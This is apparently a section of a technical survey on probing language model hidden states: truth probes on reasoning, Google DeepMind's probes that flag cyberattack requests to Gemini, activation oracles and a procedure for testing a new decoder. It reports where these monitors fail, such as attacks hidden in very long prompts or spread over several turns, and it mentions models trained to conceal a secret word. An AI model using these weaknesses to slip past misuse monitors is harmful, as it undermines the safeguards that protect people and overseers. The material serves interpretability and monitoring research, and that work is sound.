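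Much of this may reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than any assessment of the solution. Half the problems were easy and half hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.77 within the easy problems and 0.72 within the hard ones. By 32 tokens it had risen to 0.84 and 0.76, so the states do seem to gain information about the outcome as the model reasons.

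The limit of 512 tokens per solution is a bigger concern. At those accuracies, Qwen3-8B got about 620 problems wrong, and David reports that 566 solutions were unfinished at the limit. If both figures describe the same run and unfinished solutions counted as wrong, the probe could have scored well by predicting which problems need more than 512 tokens. The length baseline doesn't rule this out, because it used only the tokens written so far. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether a verdict survives a long chain of reasoning.

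### How Google DeepMind reads very long inputs

Developers can probe models that outsiders can't. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the work informed probes that Google now uses in its public products. The probes in the paper detect misuse rather than falsehood, but they share with truth probes the problem that the relevant words may be a tiny part of a very long text.

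Let $s_j$ be a probe's score at token $j$ of $n$. Three ways to combine the scores are the average, the maximum, and the highest weighted average over any ten tokens in a row, with learned weights $\alpha_j$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j,\qquad \max_j s_j,\qquad \max_t\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

If a probe gives 100 tokens of a harmful request a score of 5 and the other 899,900 tokens of the prompt a score of −1, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, while the maximum is 5. But using the maximum can cause false positives on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores high by chance, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one such token.

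Kramár and colleagues found both problems in practice. The probes in the table saw only short prompts in training, except where stated.

| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts (%) | False alarms on long ordinary prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 |
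| Maximum | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 |

Averaging over tokens is often reasonable for short texts in an encoder, but it fails almost completely here. Training on long prompts fixed the attention-weighted average but cost 22 times as much. The ten-token probe did nearly as well without that training, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for further tests, though it still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns. They got the lowest overall error by sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain, although the error bars were wide.

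Outsiders can't check most of this because they have no access to Gemini's hidden states or to the user traffic in the training data, and Kramár and colleagues say only that the probes read a layer from the middle of the model. But outsiders can try the same ways of combining scores on open models.

A decoder's activations can't reflect whether a claim is true before the claim is complete. To find one false claim in a long answer, it therefore makes more sense to take the probe's highest falsehood score over the ends of claims than over all tokens.

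### Language models that describe hidden states

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. A newer method trains a language model to answer many different questions about another model's hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, call such a model an activation oracle. It is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and one placeholder token for each hidden state it receives. After its second layer, the oracle adds a rescaled copy of the hidden state $v_i$ to its own state $h_i$ at the placeholder:

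$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as the oracle's own state, so the method can handle states from different layers. The oracle was trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about a chatbot's instructions, classified texts (including Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements), and predicted the words just before or after the states it received.

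An oracle can read a whole sequence of states, so the researcher doesn't have to pick a single token, but which states it reads still affects the results. Karvonen and colleagues got better results from the full sequence in every test but one. In that test, which used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the single state at the start of the model's turn worked better. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when the oracle read only the last token and 2.10 when it read the last 50. The best single layer was 62% of the way up the model, and five neighbouring layers together did better, which fits the results for probes.

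Oracles have a serious flaw when used for questions about truth, because an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the hidden states and answer from its own knowledge. The oracle is a copy of the model under study and contains the same factual knowledge, so its answers would look just like a successful reading.

Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning models on facts about 100 invented people, which the oracle had never seen. The model under study then read only a person's name, and the oracle had to give details such as the person's favourite food. For open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right about 35% of the time. So oracles can extract facts that aren't in the text, but not reliably.

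Oracles also give confident wrong answers. In a secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues asked the same question ten times and kept only answers that at least eight samples agreed on. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer in only 19.4% of cases. Oracles they trained on narrow tasks did no better than linear probes. For a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement is true, a probe takes less compute and is easier to check. An oracle is more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know what to ask.

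Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made a similar method easier to inspect. Instead of the hidden states, the model that answers the questions receives only the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts for each token, so a person can look up which concepts an answer could have relied on. A wrong or empty answer from any of these systems is weak evidence that the information is missing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explicitly distinguishes what a hidden state contains from what an oracle can put into words.

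### A procedure for a new decoder

Suppose a researcher has a new 40-layer chat model and wants to know whether its hidden states show which claims about a set of company reports are true.

1. **Write the claims.** Put each report first and one claim about it last, in the chat format that the model will meet in use. End every claim with a full stop. Make half the claims true and half false, and use "not" equally often in both halves. Set aside all reports on one topic, such as mining, and divide the rest into training, validation and test sets so that no report appears in two of them.

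2. **Sweep tokens and layers.** Record the states at the claim's last word, at the full stop, and at the three tokens after it. With 40 layers this gives 200 places to probe. Train a difference-in-means probe and a logistic regression probe at each place, and use the validation set to choose the best. Also try averaging the scores over all layers at the best token.

3. **Give random probes the same chance.** With $n_1$ true and $n_0$ false claims, the AUROC of a probe unrelated to truth varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

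$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}$$

For 200 true and 200 false claims, this is 0.029. If the 200 places were independent and the researcher could flip each probe's direction, the best random probe would reach about 0.59 by luck. In practice, random directions can do much better, as Roger found with UnifiedQA, so they are worth running. The researcher should choose the best random probe on the validation set too, then compare it with the trained probe on the test set.

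4. **Test negations and the new topic separately.** If the direction reverses on negated claims, which an average over both kinds would hide, try a later layer or more varied training claims. If the probe fails only on the mining reports, it has probably learned something specific to the other topics.

5. **Take away the evidence.** Run the test claims again without their reports. If the probe does just as well, it is responding to the wording of the claims or to facts the model already knew. Swapping in another company's report is a stricter test, because some true claims become false and the scores should change with them.

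6. **Compare the probe with the model's answer.** Ask the model whether each claim is true and rank the claims by how much more probable "true" is than "false". Then train a classifier on that score, with and without the probe's score. If the probe adds nothing on the test set, asking the model is simpler. If it adds something, read the claims on which the two disagree, since any latent knowledge should show up there.

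7. **Repeat the test under the conditions of use.** If users will argue with the model, include conversations in which they do. If the model will reason first, compare the claim's full stop with the end of the reasoning, and let the reasoning finish. To find out whether the model uses the direction, add it to the states of false claims and check whether the answers change more than they do with a random direction of the same length.
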